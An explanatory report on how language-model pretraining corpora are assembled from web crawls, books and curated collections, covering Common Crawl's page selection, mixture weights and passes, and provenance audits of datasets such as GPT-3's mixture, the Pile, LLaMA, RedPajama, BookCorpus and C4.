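# How language-model pretraining corpora are assembled from public sources, and what their provenance records show

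## What goes into a pretraining corpus, and what a provenance record is

A pretraining corpus is the text developers first train a language model on, before the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. During pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters to make the right continuation more likely. The corpus is made up of documents such as web pages, books, forum threads and code files. A tokenizer cuts each document into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Developers also measure corpora in tokens, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives 200 billion to 20 trillion as the typical range.

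Developers build a pretraining corpus from text that people had already published, almost always for other purposes, and their choice of sources affects the finished model. Patterns that are common in the corpus become common in the output, as Barolo notes, and rare ones stay rare. So anyone who wants to know why a model is weak in some language, or whether it learned from a particular newspaper, needs an account of the sources. The early corpora came with almost no such account, but California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary.

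### The kinds of source

Most of the tokens usually come from a web crawl, an archive of pages that a program fetched by following links. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that most builders since 2020 have combined large chunks of crawl with several "targeted" sources, small, well-defined collections that they regard as high in quality. The targeted sources alone don't contain enough text, and the crawl is full of menus, error messages and duplicate passages. By Barolo's figures, Common Crawl data makes up 85.3% of Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus that the research institute AI2 released in full.

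The kinds of source that recur are these:

- Web crawl supplies volume and variety: shops, blogs, manuals and government pages, in many languages and of every quality.
- Books supply long, connected prose. Project Gutenberg, a library of free ebooks, has more than 75,000.
- Curated collections are texts that somebody had already selected or organised for another purpose. Wikipedia supplies encyclopedia articles in a fairly uniform style, archives such as arXiv supply scientific papers, and GitHub supplies code.
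- Forum dumps are bulk exports of discussion sites such as Stack Exchange. They supply questions with answers, and arguments.
- News archives supply dated reporting, from digitised newspapers or from news sites. Common Crawl runs a separate News Crawl because its monthly schedule suits developing stories badly.

Much of this material belongs to the digital commons, a term Aldana and Gutermuth use in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) for forums, encyclopedias, digitised books and newspapers, code and papers that are in the public domain or under an open licence. A general web crawl collects pages regardless of their licence.

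The kinds of sources also overlap. Common Crawl's table of the largest sites in its December 2025 crawl lists 4.3 million pages from wikipedia.org and about 102,000 from gutenberg.org, so a builder who adds a Wikipedia dump to a crawl gets some articles twice.

### Common Crawl and how it chooses pages

Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, to give outsiders the kind of web data that only large search companies then held. Anyone can download its archive for free. Common Crawl says the archive exceeds ten petabytes and grows roughly once a month by a crawl of about two billion pages. The August 2026 crawl has 2.14 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but Baack found that almost everyone else who discloses their training data uses Common Crawl.

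Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone, and limits how fast it sends requests. Some publishers dispute how the foundation has treated their material, and the foundation rejects the charge. CCBot has far more candidate pages than it can fetch, so it has to choose among them. The engineer Sebastian Nagel, replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, described the crawl as a stratified sample. Each registered domain, such as wikipedia.org, is a stratum, and the domain's rank in harmonic centrality determines how many pages are sampled from it.

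Harmonic centrality measures how few links separate a page or site from the rest of the web. The score for a page x is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other page y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. Pages with no path to x add nothing. In an example from Search Engine Journal, 50 pages link directly to x and count 1 each, 100 are two links away and count 1/2 each, and 150 are three links away and count 1/3 each, for a score of 150. Common Crawl computes the scores from the links in its recent crawls. When it released its first in-house graph, covering 385 million hosts, Common Crawl (2017) noted that spam has less influence on this ranking.

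Common Crawl's release notes from 2018 and 2019 list several sources of candidate pages: sitemaps (the page lists that sites publish for search engines), news feeds, a random sample of outgoing links, and a side crawl that goes at most six links out from the homepages of the 50 million top-ranked hosts and domains. Nagel wrote in 2024 that only the weights and thresholds had changed since the earlier descriptions of the sampling.

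Common Crawl is a sample of the web, and nobody has a good figure for the size of the whole. In the thread *CC as % of the web?* (Allison, 2025), Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that servers now generate most pages on request and vary them by cookie and country, so the open web has no fixed size. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, added that the crawl is "by no means comprehensive". *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the main crawl engineer, who called the idea that the crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true".

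Common Crawl gives well-linked sites larger quotas, but many of the biggest sites restrict crawlers, and its own crawler, CCBot, tries not to overload any server. Common Crawl therefore warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. The number of pages crawled from a site is also a poor measure of how much people use it. In the December 2025 crawl, blogspot.com has the most pages, with 0.89% of the total, followed by wikipedia.org with 0.20%. The wholesale marketplace made-in-china.com has 1.4 million pages, about seven times as many as amazon.com and more than five times as many as github.com.

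Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) observe in *Hubs or Fringes* that commercial incentives and language demographics shape who links to whom, so selecting by link centrality can underrepresent regions and languages whose sites are less interconnected. English benefits from this and from the crawl's history. Common Crawl (2024) said its data "has always been biased towards English content" and invited speakers of other languages to submit addresses as starting points. Vaughan (2025) counted 4,700 such addresses from 67 contributors, a small number compared with two billion pages, though each address can lead the crawler to many more.

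Successive crawls are not independent samples either. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) starts with a simple model in which every address has the same chance c of being in a given crawl and the same chance α of surviving until the next. Under this model, the share of one crawl that reappears t crawls later is c·αᵗ. Two ways of estimating c and α from Common Crawl's data for 2020 to 2025 gave different answers, though they should agree if the model is right. The mismatch mostly disappears if there is a persistent core of well-linked sites that every crawl captures and a changing shell that each crawl captures only in part. The core then makes up a larger share of any single crawl than of the population. Single pages behave differently, because Common Crawl's crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change (Common Crawl, 2026). One month's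 crawl therefore understates how much of a site the whole archive holds.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, suggests that this way of choosing pages doesn't favour good training text. Across 5.65 million hosts in an early 2024 crawl, the correlation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of the host's pages that passed a quality filter was −0.08. In simulations with a budget of 10% of the pages, taking hosts in order of centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as taking them at random, depending on the classifier. Choosing hosts with perfect knowledge of their quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Fetching three pages from each host, scoring them and fetching more only where the scores were high came close to that result.

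Ostendorff estimates that the 2024 crawl did not fetch 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses were already known, many of them from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, and "quality" means only a classifier's guess at usefulness for pretraining. Nobody has yet run the three-page policy as a live crawl or trained a model on the result. Still, as Paris and colleagues point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

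### From raw files to training text

Corpus builders usually collect the sources, extract the text, filter it, deduplicate it, weight the sources and shuffle the result, in that order.

Corpus builders collect most of their text by downloading it. Common Crawl distributes raw files that contain each server's full response, and Wikipedia and some forums offer periodic dumps. Extraction then removes code, navigation and layout, which make up most of the data. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the raw files of that crawl take up 82.68 TiB compressed and the plain text from them 5.69 TiB, about 7% as much. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the extraction tool trafilatura on Common Crawl's whole archive of 194.9 billion page captures and recovered at least 500 characters of clean text from only 58% of them.

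Filtering decides which extracted documents stay in the corpus, and it removes most crawled pages. The usual methods, according to Baack, are keeping only certain languages, dropping pages that contain words from a blocklist, applying rules of thumb such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and training a classifier to recognise pages that resemble a reference set. For Pile-CC, the crawl portion of a corpus called the Pile, the research group EleutherAI used as its reference set the text of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. It set the classifier's threshold to get the amount of text it needed, so the target size determined how strict the quality standard was.

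Deduplication removes exact or near copies of documents or passages. Both the web and Common Crawl's archive of it contain repeated material. Of the 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl, only 479 million were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. A builder who combined several months of crawls without deduplicating them would unintentionally train on many pages repeatedly.

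### Pool, mixture and passes

After deduplication each source has a pool, all the cleaned text available from it. The builder still has to decide how much of each pool the model will read. That decision is the mixture, a vector of weights

p = (p₁, p₂, …, pₖ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = 1,

where pᵢ is the share of training tokens that comes from source i. Weights need not go to whole sources. Researchers who study mixtures use the word "domain" for any group of documents with its own weight, which may be a source or one topic within a source, and which has nothing to do with domain names.

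Let R be the training budget, the total number of tokens the model will process, and Nᵢ the size of source i's pool in tokens. Training draws pᵢR tokens from source i, so the number of passes, or complete readings of that source, is

passes over source i = pᵢ × R / Nᵢ.

Take an invented corpus with three sources and a budget of one trillion tokens:

| Source | Pool (Nᵢ) | Weight (pᵢ) | Tokens drawn | Passes |
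|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 4 trillion | 0.80 | 800 billion | 0.2 |
| Books | 100 billion | 0.15 | 150 billion | 1.5 |
| Encyclopedia | 10 billion | 0.05 | 50 billion | 5 |

The model trains on the encyclopedia five times but on only a fifth of the crawl. If the builder had weighted each source by the size of its pool, which researchers call the natural distribution, the model would have made 0.24 passes over every source. The encyclopedia would then have supplied about 2.4 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of what it supplies with five passes.

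People often confuse a source's share of the pool with its weight in the mixture. Baack and Common Crawl both write that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl, but that figure is the crawl's share of the pool. OpenAI gave the crawl a smaller weight in the mixture.

In the last step, the training program shuffles documents from all the sources together, so that each small batch has roughly the intended mix and the model isn't trained on all the books before all the code. After that, the stream of tokens doesn't show where a passage came from unless the builder kept a label for it.

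### The parts of a provenance record

A provenance record is a written account of where a source came from, how documents were selected from it, and how those documents were turned into training text.

Origin means where the text came from and when, precisely enough for someone else to find it again. Common Crawl records this well. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* describes its index, which has one row per fetched page with the address, the time of fetching, the detected languages, the file type, and the page's exact byte position in the archive. The equivalent would be the edition and the scan for a book, and the date of the dump for a forum.

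Selection is the rule that determined which documents were included. Crawled text is selected at least twice, first by the crawler and then by the corpus builder, and records of both rounds tend to lack detail. Common Crawl's selection depends on a few settings, such as page budgets for each host and centrality thresholds, and Paris and colleagues note that the effect of these settings on coverage cannot be determined directly from the data. Ostendorff notes that published corpora typically omit the rejected pages and the full range of classifier scores. To compare kept pages with discarded ones, Ostendorff had to return to the raw files and re-extract and rescore about three million documents.

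Transformation covers everything that altered the documents, including the extraction tool, the removal of duplicate passages, the reformatting of tables or comment threads into plain text, and any rewriting by a language model. It also covers small technical settings such as file-size limits. Common Crawl cut files off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since then, so a long document in an older crawl may stop partway through, and a reader of the corpus could not tell why.

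Developers differ in how much of this they make public. According to Barolo, companies with proprietary models usually share when data collection stopped, the number of tokens or the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Many others release a model's parameters but not the data. A few projects publish everything, including AI2's OLMo, whose first models were trained on the Dolma corpus.

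## 2015 to 2023: mixtures set by hand, from BookCorpus to LLaMA

Until about 2019, most builders had no mixture weights to choose because they usually trained a language model on one kind of text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) lists news articles, Wikipedia and fiction as the usual choices. By early 2023, the best-documented mixtures had between five and 22 sources, and builders had chosen nearly all of the weights by judgement.

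### BookCorpus and the news corpora

The fiction often came from BookCorpus. In *Aligning Books and Movies*, Zhu, Kiros and colleagues (2015) trained a model on this large collection of books to compare sentences by meaning, so that they could match films with the books they were based on. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) puts the original collection at 11,038 books and describes its writers as not yet published. OpenAI used BookCorpus to train its first GPT model in 2018, and Google combined it with Wikipedia to train BERT, a model for language understanding. Audits of the collection's contents began only in 2021.

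The news corpora also held a single kind of text. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes CC-News as a Common Crawl Foundation dataset made up entirely of news articles from the web. Rowan Zellers and colleagues extracted RealNews from Common Crawl's archive in 2019, and Gao and colleagues list it beside Wikipedia and BookCorpus among the training sets of the time. Of the large mixtures that followed, only DeepMind's gave news its own weight, while the others included it with their web pages.

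### WebText, C4 and the case for variety

OpenAI argued for varied training text on the grounds that predicting text well can require a model to perform other tasks. If a web page quotes a sentence in English and then gives it in French, the model has to translate to predict the French words, even though nobody has labelled the passage as a translation exercise. Radford and colleagues found such passages scattered through ordinary pages, including one in which a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" prefers the French "parfum". They reasoned that a larger and more varied corpus would contain demonstrations of more tasks, and that a big enough model would learn those tasks in order to predict the text.

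Common Crawl was varied enough, but OpenAI found many unintelligible documents in its early experiments with it. Another team had kept only the pages that resembled a particular test, but OpenAI didn't want to assume in advance which tasks the model would face. Instead, it relied on Reddit users to select pages for its dataset, WebText. It collected every outbound link posted on Reddit up to December 2017 that had at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes for and against. The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, after deduplication and cleaning. OpenAI removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

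GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on WebText, beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language-modelling test sets without any training on them. This is limited evidence for the value of varied training text, because the main comparison was between four model sizes, from 117 million parameters up, all trained on WebText. It shows the effect of model size, but not how much the corpus contributed.

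OpenAI never released the full WebText, as *MixCE* (2023) notes, and OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes part of the cleaning as undisclosed. Outsiders rebuilt the dataset from the published method. EleutherAI's version, OpenWebText2, uses Reddit links up to April 2020 and has 17.1 million documents.

Google's C4, also from 2019, relied on automatic cleaning instead of human votes. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, put it at 175 billion tokens, all from Common Crawl. Its filter consisted mostly of rules of thumb, and Gao and colleagues thought some were too aggressive, such as dropping every line that doesn't end in punctuation. Although C4 has only one source, DeepMind and Meta later included it in their mixtures.

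### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The filtered crawl alone held 410 billion, enough to train the model without repeating any passage. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) still sampled more often from "datasets we view as higher-quality", which meant repeating some sources, because they had found lightly filtered crawl to be worse than curated collections. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports no trials of other sampling weights.

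The same preferences shaped the crawl itself. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books from raw crawl pages, and it gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. They kept a page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 came out above 1 − s. With the function they used, this works out to

chance of keeping a page = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

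The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. It keeps 42% of pages that score 0.9, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, and about one in 500 of those that score 0, so a few low-scoring pages get through. There was some experimental support for the filter, which lowered the model's prediction error on several kinds of text from outside the corpus. The collections with extra weight also helped to define what a good web page was.

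The table below shows the mixture. The "calculated" column is each weight multiplied by 300 billion and divided by the size of the pool, and the last column gives OpenAI's own figures.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Weight | Tokens drawn (billion) | Passes, calculated | Passes, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 60% | 180 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 66 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
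| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 24 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 24 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Filtered Common Crawl text makes up 82% of GPT-3's data pool but 60% of its training mixture. WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, makes up under 4% of the pool but more than a fifth of the mixture. If the sources had been sampled in proportion to their size, the model would have made 0.6 passes over each one.

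Brown and colleagues write that they sampled the crawl and Books2 less than once and the other sources two to three times, though their table gives a slightly higher figure of 3.4 passes for Wikipedia. They accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data", overfitting being the tendency to learn particular passages by heart.

Rounding explains most of the gaps between the last two columns, and why the weights add up to 101%. A weight printed as 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a pool printed as 3 billion tokens could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, so the number of passes over Wikipedia could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.2. Rounding doesn't explain WebText2, where even the most favourable values give 3.3 passes against the published 2.9. If 2.9 is right and the pool is 19 billion tokens, WebText2 supplied about 18% of the training text, not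 22%. One of the three numbers in that row must be wrong, and the rest of the table doesn't show which.

The two book collections got equal weights although Books2 is more than four times as large, so training covered Books1 twice and less than half of Books2. Books2 got less than the 11% it would have had in proportion to its size. That suggests OpenAI thought less of it, but Brown and colleagues give no reason. They describe the pair only as "internet-based books corpora", without titles, origin or dates. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that both are much larger than BookCorpus and that OpenAI had not released either.

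People tend to fill gaps like this one with guesses. Gao and colleagues describe Books1 and Books2 as fiction, but OpenAI's paper does not. *A Survey of Large Language Models* lists BookCorpus as training data for GPT-2, but OpenAI trained that model on WebText.

OpenAI published no training mixture for GPT-3.5, so outsiders had to work backwards from its tokenizer. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on which character sequences were frequent in the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that the text used for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6% code, 27.3% web text, 6.8% books and 0.2% academic articles. The model's training data may have had a different mixture.

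### The Pile

EleutherAI released the Pile in December 2020. Gao and colleagues argued that many small, good sources would give a model broader knowledge than a few large ones, partly because earlier work had found that models learn a new field from relatively little text. They combined 22 components, 14 of which they had newly built, into an 825 GiB corpus. The table groups the components by the number of passes EleutherAI assigned and gives each one's weight in the mixture, measured in bytes.

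| Passes | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| 3 | English Wikipedia 1.53% |
| 2.5 | Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, 2.17% |
| 2 | PubMed Central (biomedical papers) 14.40%; OpenWebText2 10.01%; arXiv papers 8.96%; Stack Exchange 5.13%; US patent backgrounds 3.65%; PubMed abstracts 3.07%; DeepMind Mathematics (school-style problems) 1.24%; Ubuntu chat logs 0.88%; European Parliament proceedings 0.73%; Hacker News 0.62%; YouTube subtitles 0.60%; PhilPapers (philosophy) 0.38%; US health-research grant abstracts 0.30%; Enron emails 0.14% |
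| 1.5 | Books3 12.07%; FreeLaw (US court opinions) 6.12%; OpenSubtitles (film and television) 1.55%; BookCorpus2 0.75% |
| 1 | Pile-CC (filtered crawl) 18.11%; GitHub code 7.59% |

OpenAI had set weights, and the number of passes followed from them. EleutherAI worked the other way round: it chose the passes eᵢ first, and the weights followed from the pool sizes Nᵢ:

pᵢ = eᵢNᵢ / (e₁N₁ + … + e₂₂N₂₂).

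EleutherAI included PubMed Central's 90.27 GiB of text twice in the Pile, so it accounts for 180.5 GiB of the 1,254 GiB total, or 14.4%. The extra copies are in the corpus itself, so one pass through the Pile includes three passes through Wikipedia.

The number of passes was a matter of judgement, which Gao and colleagues explain more fully than OpenAI did. They gave more passes to academic text, which they thought the best, and to small sources that would otherwise have had little effect. They allowed no source more than three passes and tried to stay at two. They kept a random 95 GiB of their 631 GiB of GitHub code to limit the size of the corpus. They left out the US Congressional Record because it contained so much racist material, and fan fiction because other text was easier to get. Books3, the largest book component, came from a copy of a private file-sharing site, which later made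 it a subject of lawsuits.

To test whether the mixture helped, Gao and colleagues trained three models with the same architecture and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. The first was trained on the Pile, the second on raw English pages from Common Crawl, and the third on the English part of CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered to favour pages resembling Wikipedia. They scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of a test text, where lower is better.

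| Test | Pile | CC-100 | Raw crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out Pile text (bits per byte) | 0.943 | 1.329 | 1.128 |
| GitHub code only | 0.560 | 1.651 | 0.930 |
| arXiv papers only | 0.795 | 1.816 | 1.264 |
| Pile-CC only | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.029 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy) | 50.1% | 49.7% | 43.8% |

The Pile model did much better on code and scientific papers and only slightly better on web pages, as one would expect if a model mostly improves on the kinds of text it has read. The held-out text came from the same 22 components as the training text, which favoured the Pile. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use long context to predict the last word of a passage, is more neutral, and there the Pile model and the CC-100 model scored about the same. The experiment supports the claim that a varied corpus widens the range of text a model can handle, but not any particular set of weights,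 because EleutherAI tested only one.

The raw crawl also beat CC-100 on the Pile's test text, although CC-100 was cleaner and did better on LAMBADA. Gao and colleagues suspect that CC-100's filter removed too much text that was unlike Wikipedia, including code and formulas.

The Pile paper also tested whether GPT-3 had missed anything by learning mainly from web pages and books. Raw scores can't show this, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. The paper instead measured how much worse GPT-3 did on each component than on OpenWebText2, which resembles GPT-3's training data, and subtracted the same difference for a smaller model trained on the Pile. By this measure, GPT-3 was weak on biomedical and arXiv papers, court opinions, patents, code and mathematics problems. The method is rough because the two models differ in size, but it gives an empirical reason for including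 these components.

### MassiveText

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on a mixture it named MassiveText. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives the pools and weights below. The passes over each pool are calculated from Gopher's training budget of 300 billion tokens.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
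| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own filtered web text) | 506 | 48% | 0.28 |
| Books | 560 | 27% | 0.14 |
| C4 | 182 | 10% | 0.16 |
| News | 676 | 10% | 0.04 |
| GitHub | 422 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 2% | 1.5 |

Gopher was trained on only about an eighth of the 2.35 trillion tokens available. News was the largest pool, but training used less than a twentieth of it. Because there was so much text, Wikipedia was the only source used more than once.

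Rae and colleagues did test some of their weights. They fixed Wikipedia at 2% to get at least one full pass over it, and GitHub at 3% so that the model would learn mainly from prose but see some code. They then tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95% among web, books, C4 and news, and measured the loss on four test sets. More books lowered the loss on LAMBADA, whose passages come from books, and more C4 lowered it on held-out C4 text, so the best mixture depended on the choice of tests. They picked 50% MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% C4 and 10% news, which did well on all four test sets and best on Curation Corpus, a summarisation set.

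Seven trials are few for setting the proportions of four sources, so the best of them may not be the best possible mixture. The published weights also differ slightly from that winning mixture. Thirty per cent of 95% is 28.5%, but the table lists 27% for books, perhaps so that the column adds up to 100.

The Gopher paper includes a datasheet, a standard list of questions about a dataset's origin and handling that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. EleutherAI also prepared one for the Pile. DeepMind's datasheet gives the collection dates for the web, code and Wikipedia text, the code licences it accepted, and the publication years of the books, 1500 to 2008. It does not identify the sources of the 4 million books or the 1.1 billion news documents, beyond describing the data as publicly available text. DeepMind distributed neither the corpus nor the software that produced it, so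 nobody outside the company could inspect them.

### LLaMA

For its LLaMA models of February 2023, Meta returned to sources that anyone could download. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) criticise other developers for entries such as "Books – 2TB" and say they mostly reused sources from earlier models. The training mixture was 67% filtered Common Crawl, 15% C4, 4.5% each of GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% arXiv papers and 2% Stack Exchange. The books came from Project Gutenberg and Books3.

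Touvron and colleagues report experimental support for one of these choices. In exploratory runs, they found that combining differently cleaned versions of Common Crawl improved performance, so they added C4 to their own filtered crawl. They publish no figures for this finding, which would justify including C4 but not giving it a weight of 15%. They give no reason for the other six weights.

The mixtures for GPT-3, the Pile, MassiveText and LLaMA have 40 weights in total. Only four come from a published trial, in which DeepMind tested MassiveText's weights for web, books, C4 and news. With so little testing, the weights vary widely. Books make up 16% of GPT-3's mixture, 15% of the Pile, 27% of MassiveText and 4.5% of LLaMA's. General web text, including Common Crawl and pages linked from Reddit, ranges from 28% in the Pile to 82% in both GPT-3 and LLaMA. All four teams weighted Wikipedia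 more heavily than its size alone would imply. Systematic searches for better weights started only around 2023.

The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, scored a few points below DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Touvron and colleagues suggested this might be because LLaMA's training data included only 177 GB of books and papers, while the other models had up to 2 TB of books, but they didn't test the idea. On most benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size. That is a good result for public sources, but the mixture can't be the only reason for it, because LLaMA-13B was trained on one trillion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion.

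The record is uneven here too. *Dolma* (2024) checks LLaMA's description of its training data item by item and finds nothing on whether Meta removed personal information or filtered toxic text.

### RedPajama's copy of LLaMA

Meta described its corpus but did not release it. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups published RedPajama, 1.2 trillion tokens collected by following LLaMA's recipe. The table compares the two. LLaMA's pool sizes are calculated from its weights, its passes and the 1.4 trillion tokens that its larger models were trained on. RedPajama's shares come from *SlimPajama-DC* (2023).

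| Source | LLaMA weight | LLaMA passes | LLaMA pool (billion tokens) | RedPajama pool (billion tokens) | RedPajama share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 1.10 | 853 | 878 | 72.6% |
| C4 | 15% | 1.06 | 198 | 175 | 14.4% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 98 | 59 | 4.9% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 26 | 24 | 2.0% |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 28 | 26 | 2.1% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | 33 | 28 | 2.3% |
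| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 27 | 20 | 1.7% |

RedPajama reproduced LLaMA's source datasets fairly closely, except for code, but it did not reproduce the mixture. Wikipedia and books each made up 4.5% of LLaMA's mixture because training made more than two passes over them. A single pass through RedPajama gives each about half that weight, so a developer has to apply Meta's weights during training to get the original mixture.

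The pools differ in content. Meta's paper described each source in about a paragraph, and Weber and colleagues list what they had to guess. Meta used five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 but didn't name them, so RedPajama's builders say they took the first snapshot of each year from 2019 to 2023. Only two of those fall in Meta's period. Meta had also trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites, but gave no details. RedPajama's builders trained their own on 300,000 such pages and set the cut-off at 0.25, which brought their crawl to roughly the size of Meta's.

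The first release of Together Computer's *RedPajama Data 1T* (2023) included Books3, which the builders later took down over copyright. The dataset's list of file checksums now covers six sources and has no entry for books.

To test the copy, Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. It scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B on HELM, a collection of language tasks. It did about as well as LLaMA on tasks where it had to write out the answer, and lagged only on those scored by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The team suspects that both the data and the hardware contributed to the gap. The older chips of the Summit supercomputer did not support the number format that modern training recipes rely on for stability, so the team had to use a different one and a lower learning rate. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the data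 because they did not have Meta's corpus to train on under the same conditions.

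## 2021 to 2023: audits of what the corpora contained

Most builders of the early corpora described, at most, how they had collected their text, and few reported what it contained. From 2021, other researchers examined the files and counted what was in them. They could often trace their findings, such as duplicate novels and machine-translated patents, to a particular choice by the builders.

### The datasheet proposal

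The auditors had a template in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Its open questions cover motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They include whether the dataset is a sample of something larger, how anyone checked that the sample is representative, and whether the people whose data it holds agreed to its use.

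Gebru and colleagues meant the datasheet questions to influence builders as well as inform users. They advised builders to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each group during the stage it covers. They opposed automating the answers because that would remove the reflection the questions were meant to prompt. When they tried drafts on product teams at two large technology companies, teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they spread those questions across the other sections. They also wrote that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or for proving what a dataset contains, which still requires inspecting the files.

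### BookCorpus

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, answered the datasheet questions for BookCorpus about six years after its release. Zhu and colleagues no longer distributed the collection, but Bandy and Vincent got the files from the original website through a security hole, which they reported. The sentence files held 984,846,357 words, exactly the published number. The books came from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, so their writers had published them, although Zhu and colleagues called the writers unpublished. Bandy and Vincent compared the files with the listings of 411,826 books on Smashwords and with BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 reconstruction that is in the Pile as BookCorpus2.

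Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus were distinct. Of these, 4,255 appear once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, 82 four times and 6 five times. The files are in folders by genre, and Bandy and Vincent note that some books were cross-listed, so the builders most likely collected each genre separately and kept every listing. As a result, the mixture was unplanned, and a single training pass over the collection included some novels five times. The collection also had 98 empty files, and 655 files fell below the builders' 20,000-word minimum, which suggests that many books were cut short.

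Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus but 16.0% of the Smashwords listings in 2021. Zhu and colleagues had taken only free books above a minimum length, and Bandy and Vincent expected that rule to distort the mix of genres. The rule can't explain the whole gap, because BookCorpusOpen used a similar one and has 18.0% romance. Duplicates in BookCorpus may account for some of the rest, since a book in two folders counts twice. The mix of books on Smashwords may also have changed between 2014 and 2021.

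Many of the books carried terms that ruled out this use. A sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times, and one directing readers who did not buy the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy appears 788 times. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus probably violated the copyright restrictions on many books, but left the nature of the violations to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406, which had been free in 2014, were no longer free.

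Bandy and Vincent could not establish who had collected the books or when, or whether Google had trained BERT on the same version. Their estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books mistakenly uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. With the correct number, their method gives about 3,210 authors.

### C4

Google had released the software for building C4 but not the corpus, and running the software cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues built and published three versions from the same April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021), so that anyone could compare the text Google's filters kept with the text they removed.

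| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 as Google defined it | 365 million | 156 billion |

**Websites.** Google's patent site, patents.google.com, supplied more of C4's tokens than any other website. Wikipedia and news sites such as the New York Times also ranked high. No single site dominates the corpus. The patent site's 90,671 documents are about one in 4,000 of the total, and it probably ranks first because patents are long.

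C4 also represents English speakers very unevenly. Just over half of the sampled pages came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that a server's location is a poor guide to where a writer lives, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from hosting alone.

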